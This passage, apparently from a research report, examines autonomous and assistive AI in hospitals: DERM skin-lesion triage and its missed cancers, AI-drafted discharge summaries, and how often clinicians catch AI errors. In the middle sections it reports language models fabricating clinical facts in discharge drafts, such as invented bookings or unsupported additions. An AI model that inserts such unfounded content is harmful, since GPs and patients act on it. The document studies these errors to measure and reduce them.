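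If hospitals discharged 10,000 patients, each with one lesion, on these results, about 50 of them would have skin cancer. The company's separate figures for each type of cancer imply that about 26 of the 50 would have a basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and rarely spreads. About 10 would have a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and about 14 would have a melanoma, the most dangerous of the three. Some of those melanomas would still be confined to the top layer of the skin. Many of the 50 would presumably come back when the lesion changed, so the harm depends on how long that takes.

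The 99.5% is a negative predictive value, the share of lesions the software labels benign that are free of cancer. It depends on both how good the software is and how common cancer is. If only one lesion in 200 were cancerous, a hospital could discharge everyone and be right 99.5% of the time. In the company's data, 10.7% of lesions were cancers, so discharging everyone would have been right only 89.3% of the time.

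Suppose a share c of the lesions are cancers, the software detects a share s of the cancers, and it clears a share b of everything else. The share of discharged patients who have cancer is then:

c(1 − s) / [c(1 − s) + (1 − c)b]

In the company's data, s is about 97.75%, and b has to be about 53.6% to give a rule-out figure of 99.5%. The table keeps both fixed and changes only how common cancer is.

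| Share of lesions that are cancer | Patients discharged, per 10,000 assessed | Cancers missed among them | Cancers missed per 10,000 discharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,309 | 2 | 4 |
| 5% | 5,103 | 11 | 22 |
| 10.7% (company data) | 4,811 | 24 | 50 |
| 20% | 4,333 | 45 | 104 |

The BBC's *AI used for skin cancer checks at London hospital* reports that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital receives about 7,000 urgent skin referrals a year and that 5% turn out to be cancer, which is close to the second row. DERM's rule-out figure there would be about 99.8%, although the software would be no better at finding cancer. The figure would also improve if GPs referred more harmless moles. Hospitals therefore need to track the share of cancers that DERM misses, but without a second read they learn of a missed cancer only when the patient returns.

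If each of the 27,000 appointments saved in the South East belonged to a different discharged patient, a 0.5% miss rate would mean 135 missed cancers a year. Dermatologists would miss some of these too. Stanciuc cites a 2024 white paper, written by the consultancy Edge Health for an NHS England programme, which found that dermatologists who saw patients in person were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma, compared with 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease. That is 110 missed melanomas per 10,000 patients cleared by dermatologists, and 20 per 10,000 cleared by DERM.

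### Evidence from outside the company

Earnshaw and colleagues, who work for the NHS and the University of Manchester, studied the first three months of DERM in Salford, from November 2024. A dermatologist checked every patient the software would have discharged. DERM had suggested a diagnosis in 311 of the checked cases, and the reviewers sent 80 of these patients to be seen in person. Four had cancers that DERM had called benign (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas).

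Four in 311 is 129 per 10,000, more than twice the company's figure. But with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 35 and 330, so the two results are compatible. The reviewers discharged the other 231 patients without a biopsy, and some may have had cancers that both the software and the reviewer missed. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. They also report a rule-out figure of 85%, but it covers only lesions that a doctor had found suspicious enough to biopsy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 99.5%.

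Three more patients had cancers that DERM had labelled as actinic keratosis, a precancer caused by sun damage. One was an invasive melanoma. A dermatologist saw all three because the precancer label kept them on the pathway, but a hospital that gave such patients low priority might have found the melanoma much later.

*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, is the largest independent assessment of DERM. It is only partly independent because the team pooled accuracy data that the company supplied. They estimated that DERM detects 96.1% of cancers. Trial data suggested that it would discharge about half of patients by itself, and that around 1% of people would go home with a cancer, mostly basal cell carcinomas. If that is 1% of everyone assessed, it is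 about 2% of those discharged, or 200 per 10,000.

An earlier dispute shows how a study can fail to count missed cancers. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported on 14,500 cases at two hospitals. The team, which included company staff, found no cancers among 1,783 patients whom a newer version of DERM had cleared. In a commentary under the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) objected that the software had never assessed a quarter of the cases and that the study left out diagnoses still pending. After the new version arrived, the recorded share of patients with cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% at one hospital and from 15.5% to 9.7% at the other. New software could not have changed how many patients had cancer, so they suspected that many were still waiting for a biopsy when the study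 ended. *Response* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) defended using data from routine care to monitor performance outside the constraints of a conventional study.

The company's newer data are better on this point because every lesion had a second read, but 22.5% of the lesions still had no confirmed outcome. Hospitals also need new evidence when the product changes. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that DERM+ detected 93.7% of melanomas in a company study, compared with 96.9% in the data behind the 99.5% figure.

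### NICE's conditions

In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. Its committee had first wanted more research before the NHS adopted DERM. After objections, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for such early decisions. The final guidance calls for regular monitoring of accuracy and for a healthcare professional to review the results of anyone with black or brown skin. NICE checks each year that the company is gathering the evidence and can withdraw the recommendation if it isn't.

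The rule about skin colour reflects a lack of data. One of the main studies had no Black participants, and in another they made up 1%. Skin Analytics' own data show no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the numbers are small because skin cancer is much rarer in these groups. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that if DERM would otherwise discharge patients with brown or black skin, the platform can automatically send them to a clinician, who may work for the NHS or for the company. This affects about 2% to 4% of patients.

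NICE compared DERM with two kinds of human assessment. In one study, DERM detected 94% of cancers, against 97% for dermatologists who looked at photographs. In another, it detected 96%, against 94% for dermatologists who saw the patient. Either difference could be due to chance, and neither study was designed to show that the software was equally good. The dermatologists who saw patients cleared 77% of the harmless lesions, while DERM cleared 45%. A hospital that already has dermatologists reading photographs may therefore gain much less from DERM than one that sees every patient in person.

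NICE's external assessors estimated that a second reader would catch three of every five cancers that DERM missed, raising the share of cancers found from 95% to about 98%. Skin Analytics estimates that second reads for a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals cost about £60,000 and use the equivalent of 900 dermatologist appointments. They use appointments because second readers often overturn the software's proposed discharges, as they did in 40% to 50% of cases in the 2023 study by Thomas and colleagues.

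If DERM discharged 3,000 of those 10,000 patients and 0.5% of them had cancer, it would miss 15 cancers. A second reader would catch 9 of these, at about £6,700 per cancer caught, but would use 900 appointments. About 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so if those appointments went to other referred patients, roughly 54 of them would have it. Those patients would eventually see a dermatologist anyway, so they would gain an earlier diagnosis. Without a second reader, the 9 might go undiagnosed until their lesions had visibly grown.

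This argument for removing the second read works only if the saved appointments shorten the wait. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) examined 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced AI triage and found no consistent change in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Results ranged from improvement to deterioration. Staff interviewed for NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* described a "transformational" effect on capacity, but the evaluators could not tell whether it came from DERM or from using photographs.

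NHS England has commissioned a larger comparison. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* will use the records of at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 trusts, about half of which use DERM. NHS and university researchers will analyse the results independently of the company. They were still setting up the study in 2026, so the South East is adopting DERM before the results are available.

### What patients accept

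Patients generally like AI as an aid to a clinician and are warier of it as a replacement. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs chose between imaginary skin-checking tools. Every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and GPs gave this more weight than the other groups did. People also preferred tools that a professional uses in a GP surgery to tools that patients use alone at home. DERM is slightly different from the tools they preferred, because NHS staff take the photograph but no clinician has to look at it.

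Evaluators for NICE's assessment drew on interviews with 21 people who had been offered DERM. The interviewees were very satisfied, especially with the speed, though it was important to some of them to know that a professional would check the result. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred to see a dermatologist and worried that people cleared by software alone would not trust the result and would go back to their GP. Each patient who did so would use up some of the time saved. Walton and colleagues found very strong resistance to unreviewed use, particularly among clinicians.

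The main result of a company poll of 268 patients at Chelsea and Westminster, reported in Medical Device Network's *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI*, was that patients preferred a computer's assessment to a wait of several weeks. This seems to point the other way, but people may well prefer a dermatologist to software and software to a long wait, which would explain both results. When hospitals ask for consent, they should tell patients how long each option takes.

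### Telephone calls after cataract surgery and normal X-rays

Dora, an automated phone system, calls patients about three weeks after routine cataract surgery, when a nurse would otherwise phone or see them. It uses speech recognition to ask about redness, pain, worse vision, floaters and flashing lights, and then decides whether the patient needs a clinician. Edward Meinert and colleagues (2024) tested it on 202 patients at two British hospitals while an ophthalmologist listened to each call and made a separate decision. Dora identified 94% of the patients whom the ophthalmologist wanted to follow up, and correctly cleared 86% of the others.

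Dora recommended discharge for 117 patients. The ophthalmologist disagreed about four, but none of the four needed further review. Another 11 of the 117 later needed an unexpected change in treatment, and the ophthalmologist had been willing to discharge all 11. A telephone call cannot detect a problem that causes no symptoms, whether Dora or a clinician makes the call, so most of the remaining risk seems to come from replacing an examination with a call. Patients were broadly happy with Dora for routine recovery but wanted a person if something had gone wrong.

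ChestLink issues a final report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. Because it requires such high confidence, it cleared only 120 images, 28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of the total. Even a safe autonomous system can therefore save radiologists little work, especially in a hospital where most patients are ill.

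The doctor who requested the X-ray still has to examine the patient, so a wrong report is one piece of evidence among several. But a patient whom DERM wrongly discharges may have no later appointment where someone could notice the mistake.

### Why inpatient discharge still needs a signature

In all published deployments of discharge software for inpatients, including Virtua Health's, a clinician still signs off. Companies that make record systems take the same approach. Epic's assistant for clinicians, Art, announced in August 2025, drafts notes and prepares orders for the clinician to sign, and Oracle Health sells a similar agent whose work the clinician also signs. Some hospitals may have removed the sign-off without reporting it publicly.

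*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* draws on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and other specialists in the United States between August and December 2025. It concludes that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care, and one interviewee described current systems as "0% autonomous". DERM contradicts this, as does LumineticsCore, which American clinics use, but the conclusion fits hospital wards much better. Interviewees explained that clinicians remain legally responsible for the outcome, so a surgeon who is "on the hook" has little reason to let software decide. They also wanted software to give the same answer to the same input every time, which AI systems often fail to do.

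Another interviewee thought that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. This helps explain why autonomous systems were first used for skin lesions and cataracts. There are usually months to catch an error involving a basal cell carcinoma, but there may be only a day to catch one when a patient with pneumonia is sent home too early.

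The size of the task also matters. DERM answers one question from a photograph taken for that purpose, while a ward discharge depends on many facts, some of which are never recorded. One interviewee gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and several forms, so software that only fills in the forms leaves most of the work undone.

The Oxford model is also far less accurate than DERM. On a ward of 100 patients, it would flag 21 and be wrong about 9 of them. DERM's equivalent error, according to the company's figures, is one patient in 200.

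## AI-drafted discharge summaries and the errors in them

On hospital wards, a language model may write the first draft of a patient's discharge summary, though a clinician still signs the discharge. The patient's GP may have little other information about the hospital stay. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which summaries that doctors wrote unaided were often late, incomplete or without a workable plan. A fair test of AI drafts therefore has to count the errors in doctors' unaided summaries too.

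### From the notes to a draft

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) describe a drafting system they built at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. Their program collected the documents filed under a patient's stay, removed the formatting and joined the notes into one text in the order staff had created them. If the text was too long for the model, GPT-4, the program split it into five overlapping pieces and had the model remove repeated passages before drafting. The program then prompted the model with instructions and four worked examples for writing two sections, the clinical summary and the plan with any requested actions.

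Some of these choices affect what the GP will read. The team left out certain nursing notes and records of board rounds (short staff meetings about each patient's progress) because they seemed less useful for a summary, but nursing notes can be the only record of how a patient manages at home. The model's standard content filter also blocked notes with language it classed as violent, so the system failed to draft some summaries until the team changed the settings.

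Junior doctors said they would not sign 20 of the first 43 drafts. After the team rewrote the prompt, the doctors turned down 7 of 39, although the form now also let them answer "yes, with minor changes". They accepted 8 of the 9 drafts in the final test, but nine drafts are too few to establish how safe the system was.

MedAgentBrief, which Stanford researchers built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, first drafts a discharge summary from the admission note and the latest progress note, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. It then revises the draft using the notes in date order, cross-checks it and adds citations to the notes. The finished summary has a one-line description of the patient, a section on each medical problem and a short account of the stay.

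The system drafts summaries overnight and emails them to doctors in the morning. A draft that arrives at 7:00 a.m. can't include that day's ward round or a potassium result from 8:40 a.m. Because the system works from notes that doctors have signed, it may also miss a result that no doctor has written about.

### Omissions, inaccuracies and fabrications

Researchers usually count three types of error. The examples below imagine a summary for the 82-year-old with pneumonia.

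| Type of error | What it means | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out something the next clinician needs | Her chest X-ray showed a shadow that needs a repeat X-ray in six weeks, but the draft does not mention it | Nobody repeats the X-ray, and a lung cancer grows for months |
| Inaccuracy | The draft misstates something in the record | Doctors paused her blood thinner for a week, but the draft says they stopped it | The GP does not restart the drug, and she has a stroke |
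| Fabrication | The draft contains something with no basis in the record | The draft says the hospital has booked a kidney test, but nobody has | The GP waits for a result that will never come, and her kidneys get worse |

Many papers call fabrications "hallucinations" or "confabulations". Citations in a summary make fabrications easier to find, because a doctor can look for the note that supports a sentence. Citations help much less with omissions, since there is no sentence to check.

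*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of these, 47 left out something relevant, 42 contained a fabrication and 10 contained an inaccuracy. Inaccuracies and fabrications were most common in the plan, which tells the next clinician what to do. Omissions were concentrated in the patient's history and the physical examination. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

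Omissions are hard to count because a reviewer has to know what the summary should have included. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) proposes that clinicians list the key facts of a case and that several language models then vote on whether the draft contains each one. This makes counting easy enough to repeat whenever the software changes, but it finds only omissions of listed facts and won't detect facts that the draft invented.

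### Ten weeks at Stanford

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief in live care from August to October 2025 on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in California. The system wrote 1,274 draft discharge summaries during 384 patients' stays. The 11 doctors on the unit could use the drafts or ignore them, and they used some of the text in 219 of the final summaries (57%).

Doctors gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm, one was likely to cause moderate harm and none had the potential for severe harm. The other 11 presumably had a potential for mild harm, but Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports 21 mild cases, which would bring the total to 110.

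The draft with the moderate rating correctly said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day treatment course and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A GP could easily have mistaken the tablets for the rest of the treatment and stopped them too soon. Two independent investigators later decided that the draft posed no risk, so even experts can disagree about how dangerous the same sentence is.

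According to TechTarget, most of the omissions involved plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, or details that the draft mentioned but should have stressed. The missing doubts seem the most worrying. If the ward team suspected that heart failure was causing some of a patient's breathlessness but the summary lists only pneumonia, her GP may prescribe more antibiotics when she gets breathless again.

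These results are encouraging, but the sample probably makes the software look better than it is. Doctors had used 88 of the 100 drafts they rated. Only 12 ratings came from the 165 cases in which they had not used the draft, and some of those drafts may have gone unused because they were poor. A hundred drafts are also too few to rule out rare errors that could cause severe harm. If 3% of all drafts contained such errors, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year, 3% would be 300 drafts with errors that a doctor would have to catch.

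April Liang, one of the Stanford researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. One draft included a patient's anaemia, which wasn't the reason for the admission but was something the GP needed to know about. Doctors are also least able to notice omissions in these patients' drafts, because they weren't there for most of the stay.

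The drafts saved less time than doctors thought. The record system's logs showed a median of 10.7 minutes per summary before the pilot and 7.8 minutes during it, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly a third of the doctors estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than the median summary took before the pilot. The logs count only time spent in the summary, so they may miss time saved on searching the notes. Average exhaustion scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they rose for two of the ten doctors who answered, and there was no comparison group.

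Stanford University kept using the tool for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar product from its record-system vendor. The pilot's error rates do not apply to that product, which must be tested separately.

### Blinded comparisons with doctors' summaries

The Stanford pilot did not count errors in summaries that doctors wrote themselves. Other researchers have counted them by asking reviewers to judge AI drafts and doctors' summaries without knowing which was which.

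*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a study at NYU Langone in New York, ten junior doctors had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each pair of summaries. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* tested a tool built into the record system of a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. The largest comparison, by researchers at Imperial College London, covered 1,294 stays at five London sites, about half with an AI draft and half with the doctor's original summary. It followed the small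 study by Carenzo and colleagues and used a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini.

| Study | Reviewers | Where AI drafts did better | Where AI drafts did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 100 stays | 22 senior doctors | More concise and coherent | Less complete, with 2.9 errors per summary against 1.8 |
| NYU Langone, 100 stays | 8 senior doctors, after editing | More complete, and editors changed 32% of the text against 45% | More fabrications |
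| Dutch hospital, 292 pairs | 8 clinicians | More concise | Less complete, and both reviewers trusted 85% against 96% |
| London, 1,294 stays | 12 doctors | Fit to sign with at most minor edits in 92% of cases against 70%, and more accurate, complete and clear | None reported |

The extra errors at UCSF were mostly minor. The 100 AI drafts contained about 290 errors, six of which could have caused permanent harm or worse. The doctors' summaries contained about 180 errors, five of them that serious. Reviewers also rated each summary's overall potential for harm from 0 to 7. Both averages were low, but the AI drafts averaged 0.84, more than twice the doctors' 0.36.

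At NYU Langone, the senior doctors saw the summaries only after the junior doctors had edited them, so the junior doctors had missed some fabrications in their hurried review.

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewers gave 26.2% of the AI's clinical summaries a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the doctors'. For the plan and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% for the AI and 51.5% for the doctors.

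The London figures also show that a draft can be "fit to sign" and still be potentially harmful. Reviewers rejected only about 8% of the AI drafts but gave about 26% a harm score of 3 or more. At least 18% of the drafts therefore had such a score but were still judged acceptable with no more than minor edits. A minor edit, such as correcting a dose, might well remove the danger, but the doctor has to make it.

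AI drafts had more errors than doctors' summaries in San Francisco but fewer harmful errors in London. A better model probably doesn't explain London's result, since GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024. The London team designed its prompt with the junior doctors who write these summaries, which probably helped. The quality of the doctors' own summaries may matter more. Reviewers at UCSF found little to worry about in the doctors' work, whereas reviewers in London gave about half of the doctors' plans a high harm score. The two studies may have used different scales, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, AI drafts would help most at hospitals whose current summaries are poor.

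### Limits of the comparisons

The doctors wrote their summaries during ordinary shifts, often with other patients waiting, and did not know that anyone would grade them. The comparison is fair if a hospital wants to know whether AI drafts are better than its current summaries, but it does not show that software summarises better than a doctor who has enough time.

A doctor may also know things that are not in the notes. If she learned at the bedside that the patient's daughter would stay for the first week and put that in the summary, a reviewer who had only the record might mark it as an error, while a model's summary would not be penalised for leaving it out. Judging both summaries against the record therefore favours the model's, which was written entirely from the record.

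As with discharge predictions, tests on old records can make the software look better than it would be in live use, because it can draw on notes from the final day that would not yet exist when a live draft was written.

Hospital stays were short in the studies from UCSF (three to six days), NYU Langone (four to eight days) and London (a median of three days, with a median patient age of 46). A frail patient who spends five weeks on three wards has a much longer record, more changes of plan and more people involved in her care after discharge. Carenzo and colleagues included long stays, averaging 15 days, and found no clear effect of length of stay, but had too few patients to detect one.

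The main limitation is that the reviewers rated the summaries rather than using them. They knew they were there to find faults, while a ward doctor is trying to send a patient home. None of the four studies tracked what GPs did with the summaries or what happened to the patients. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial on simulated cases, comes closest to testing the whole process. Clinicians who edited AI drafts produced the best discharge summaries, with an average score of 7.8 out of 10. Unedited drafts scored lowest on most measures of quality, but about the same on potential for harm as summaries written by clinicians alone.

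### The NHS tool at Chelsea and Westminster

England's most prominent drafting tool comes from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, which has used it since August 2025. It runs on the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects hospital data and is supplied by a consortium led by the American company Palantir. The government chose the tool as one of its "AI Exemplars" and planned to extend it across the NHS.

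The tool uses commercial language models to draft the narrative part of the summary. According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the minutes of an advisory meeting that April, the doctor still writes the text on medication changes, what staff have told the patient, and when the patient should seek help. The doctor then edits and signs the whole document. Having the doctor write the medication changes is sensible because a GP acts on them directly, but the model's draft could still misstate a drug in its account of the stay.

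The same advisory group first saw the tool in September 2025. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025) records that members asked whether the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had classified it as a medical device. One GP was particularly concerned about treating it as Class I, the lowest-risk class. Members also worried that the drafts would leave out clinically important information. They cited the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, whose policy is that AI-generated records should be identifiable and require the patient's explicit consent. The team replied that it was still discussing classification with the MHRA and that the tool supported clinical judgement without replacing it.

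Another objection concerned the use of patient records. Hospitals can usually rely on implied consent when they use a patient's record for that patient's care, which includes writing the discharge summary. But according to NHS England's October minutes, a member argued that using the record to develop and validate software may not count as care, and that patients would not reasonably expect it. In December, HSJ (2025), a magazine for health service managers, described a "spiralling regulatory row".

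In Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the chair of the Royal College of GPs asked for an independent evaluation before any wider rollout, including tests in high-pressure settings, with the results published in full. The BMA said it remained concerned about the speed of the rollout, despite assurances that a human would sign off every summary.

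NHS England settled the classification question by treating the tool as a Class I medical device. Manufacturers of Class I devices generally declare their own compliance with the rules, and here the manufacturer is NHS England. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that this is the first AI medical device NHS England has made. According to the April minutes, NHS England discussed the classification with the MHRA, and its own regulatory team confirmed it in January 2025. That date seems to conflict with the September 2025 minutes, which describe the discussions as ongoing, and may be an error for January 2026.

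This answered whether the tool was a device, but not the GP's complaint that Class I was too low. The BMA's representative asked again in April whether the class was still appropriate, and NHS England replied that the tool complied with current law. The MHRA is less strict about a related technology. It said that voice tools which only transcribe, summarise conversations or draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices, and the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected.

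The hospital told the April meeting that audits after discharge had found no problems, quality had improved significantly and doctors had saved 30% to 40% of their time. The meeting's minutes give no sample sizes or error rates. The time saving is plausible, since the 2.9 minutes saved at Stanford was 27% of the earlier median. NHS England acknowledged that it had no evidence yet of earlier discharges. It planned to audit a sample of summaries and add controls where doctors' review times or editing habits suggested they were not checking properly.

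The strongest argument for the tool came from the representative of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, who thought it riskier for doctors to use AI tools outside NHS control. A hospital can't audit summaries that its staff draft with a chatbot on their own phones. This is a good reason to provide an approved tool, but it isn't evidence of how many errors that tool makes.

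The data protection assessment has lagged behind the tool's use. The advisory group was still waiting for it in January 2026. In April the group heard that the team could not finish the assessment until the product reached "pilot stage". By then, however, the hospital had used the tool for eight months, and NHS England's minutes had described a continuing pilot in November 2025.

In late April 2026, EMJ described the tool as live at one NHS trust, Chelsea and Westminster. NHS England still intended to expand. An internal memo from March, which Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) obtained, set out plans for more AI on the platform, including support for discharge. The platform's own future is less certain, because the government has until the end of December 2026 to decide whether to extend the suppliers' contract, according to Powell (2026),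 in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*

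## What clinicians catch and miss when they review

A clinician's signature on an AI draft shows that the clinician accepted the text, but not how many of its errors they found. Hospitals usually answer worries about AI drafts by pointing out that a clinician signs every one, but measuring how many errors clinicians find requires comparing the draft and the signed version with the patient's record.

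### Edits and errors in a children's emergency department

The most direct comparison comes from *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a randomised trial published in October 2026. Researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either a discharge document that staff prepared from the usual template or one that a language model drafted on the hospital's own computers and a doctor checked. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with an AI draft.

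Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The model had made 22 unsupported additions, and the doctors removed 18 of them. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only 6.

An unsupported addition probably stands out because the doctor has just treated the child and knows what happened, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like ordinary medical language. For example, "PE" can stand for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung, common with pneumonia) or pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). If the 82-year-old had the fluid but her summary reported a clot, her GP might treat her for a condition she never had.

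None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Families understood both kinds of document about equally well. The trial took place at one hospital, left nearly a quarter of the randomised children out of its analysis, and did not track the children's long-term health.

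The detection rates are also imprecise, since each is based on 22 errors. The true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 95% for unsupported additions and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations. These ranges do not overlap, so doctors in this department were very probably better at catching unsupported additions than abbreviations.

Doctors changed 83% of the drafts, but a hospital couldn't tell from that figure alone whether review was working well, because an edit count doesn't measure how many errors the drafts contained. A doctor might rewrite four sentences for style and leave a wrong diagnosis in place, or change a single digit and prevent an overdose. A low count could mean either good drafts or inattentive doctors. At NYU Langone, junior doctors changed about a third of the AI text and still left fabrications in it.

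This is a problem for NHS England's plan to use review times and editing habits to identify doctors who are not checking properly. Such monitoring could identify a doctor who signs after five seconds, but not one who edits the wording without opening the patient's record. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the final records, which takes more work but measures the errors that reviewers missed.

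### How many errors are left after review

If software produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them contain an error, reviewers have 50 errors to find. If they catch a fraction d of these errors, 50 × (1 − d) remain.

| Type of error in the paediatric trial | Detection rate (d) | Errors caught, of 50 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 82% (18 of 22) | 41 | 9 |
| Wrong abbreviation expansions | 27% (6 of 22) | 14 | 36 |
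| Both types together | 55% (24 of 44) | 27 | 23 |

The same doctors signing the same documents would miss four times as many abbreviation errors as errors of the other type. They would miss only 9 abbreviation errors if the software made them in 1.25% of outputs instead of 5%. A hospital therefore cannot describe its review with a single detection rate unless it knows which errors its software tends to make.

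The combined catch rate of 55% is close to the 60% assumed in the example of when review is worthwhile. At a catch rate of 27%, reviewing a discharge would be worthwhile only if the error rate were above about 2%, rather than about 1%.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Medical researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

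*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI predictions affected diagnoses by 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The experiment predates the widespread use of language models in hospitals. In an online survey, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. They assessed the first two patients without AI and were right 73% of the time. For the next six they also saw predictions, half from a reasonably accurate model and half from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

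The accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. About half of the participants also saw a heat map of the part of the X-ray the model relied on. For the biased models, the map highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction. They mostly didn't, and accuracy among those who saw the heat map still fell by 9.1 points. The 2.3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance.

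On these figures, clinicians would benefit on average if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). Relying on software that is usually right is often sensible, but a biased model tends to be wrong about the same people each time. If it overdiagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80, younger patients get most of the benefit and older patients most of the harm.

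Training clinicians to be critical of AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

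The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants consulted the advice, which they were free to ignore. The scores also average over all six cases, including three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and cannot show whether these doctors would have done better without any.

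Diagnosing a written case is different from signing a draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that came closer to the second task. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors.

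The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four faulty drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed them all. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe. If ward doctors missed errors at the same rate, about 33 out of 50 would reach the patient or the GP. Doctors may check more carefully when the patient is real. But more than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, which gave the doctors more reason for suspicion than good software would.

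### Why reviewers miss errors

The registration of the Pakistani trial, reproduced by MedPath, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives to work quickly among the causes of automation bias. The trial did not measure any of these. Its participants had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than many doctors spend reviewing a draft, and bad advice still misled them. More time would probably help on a ward but is unlikely to be enough.

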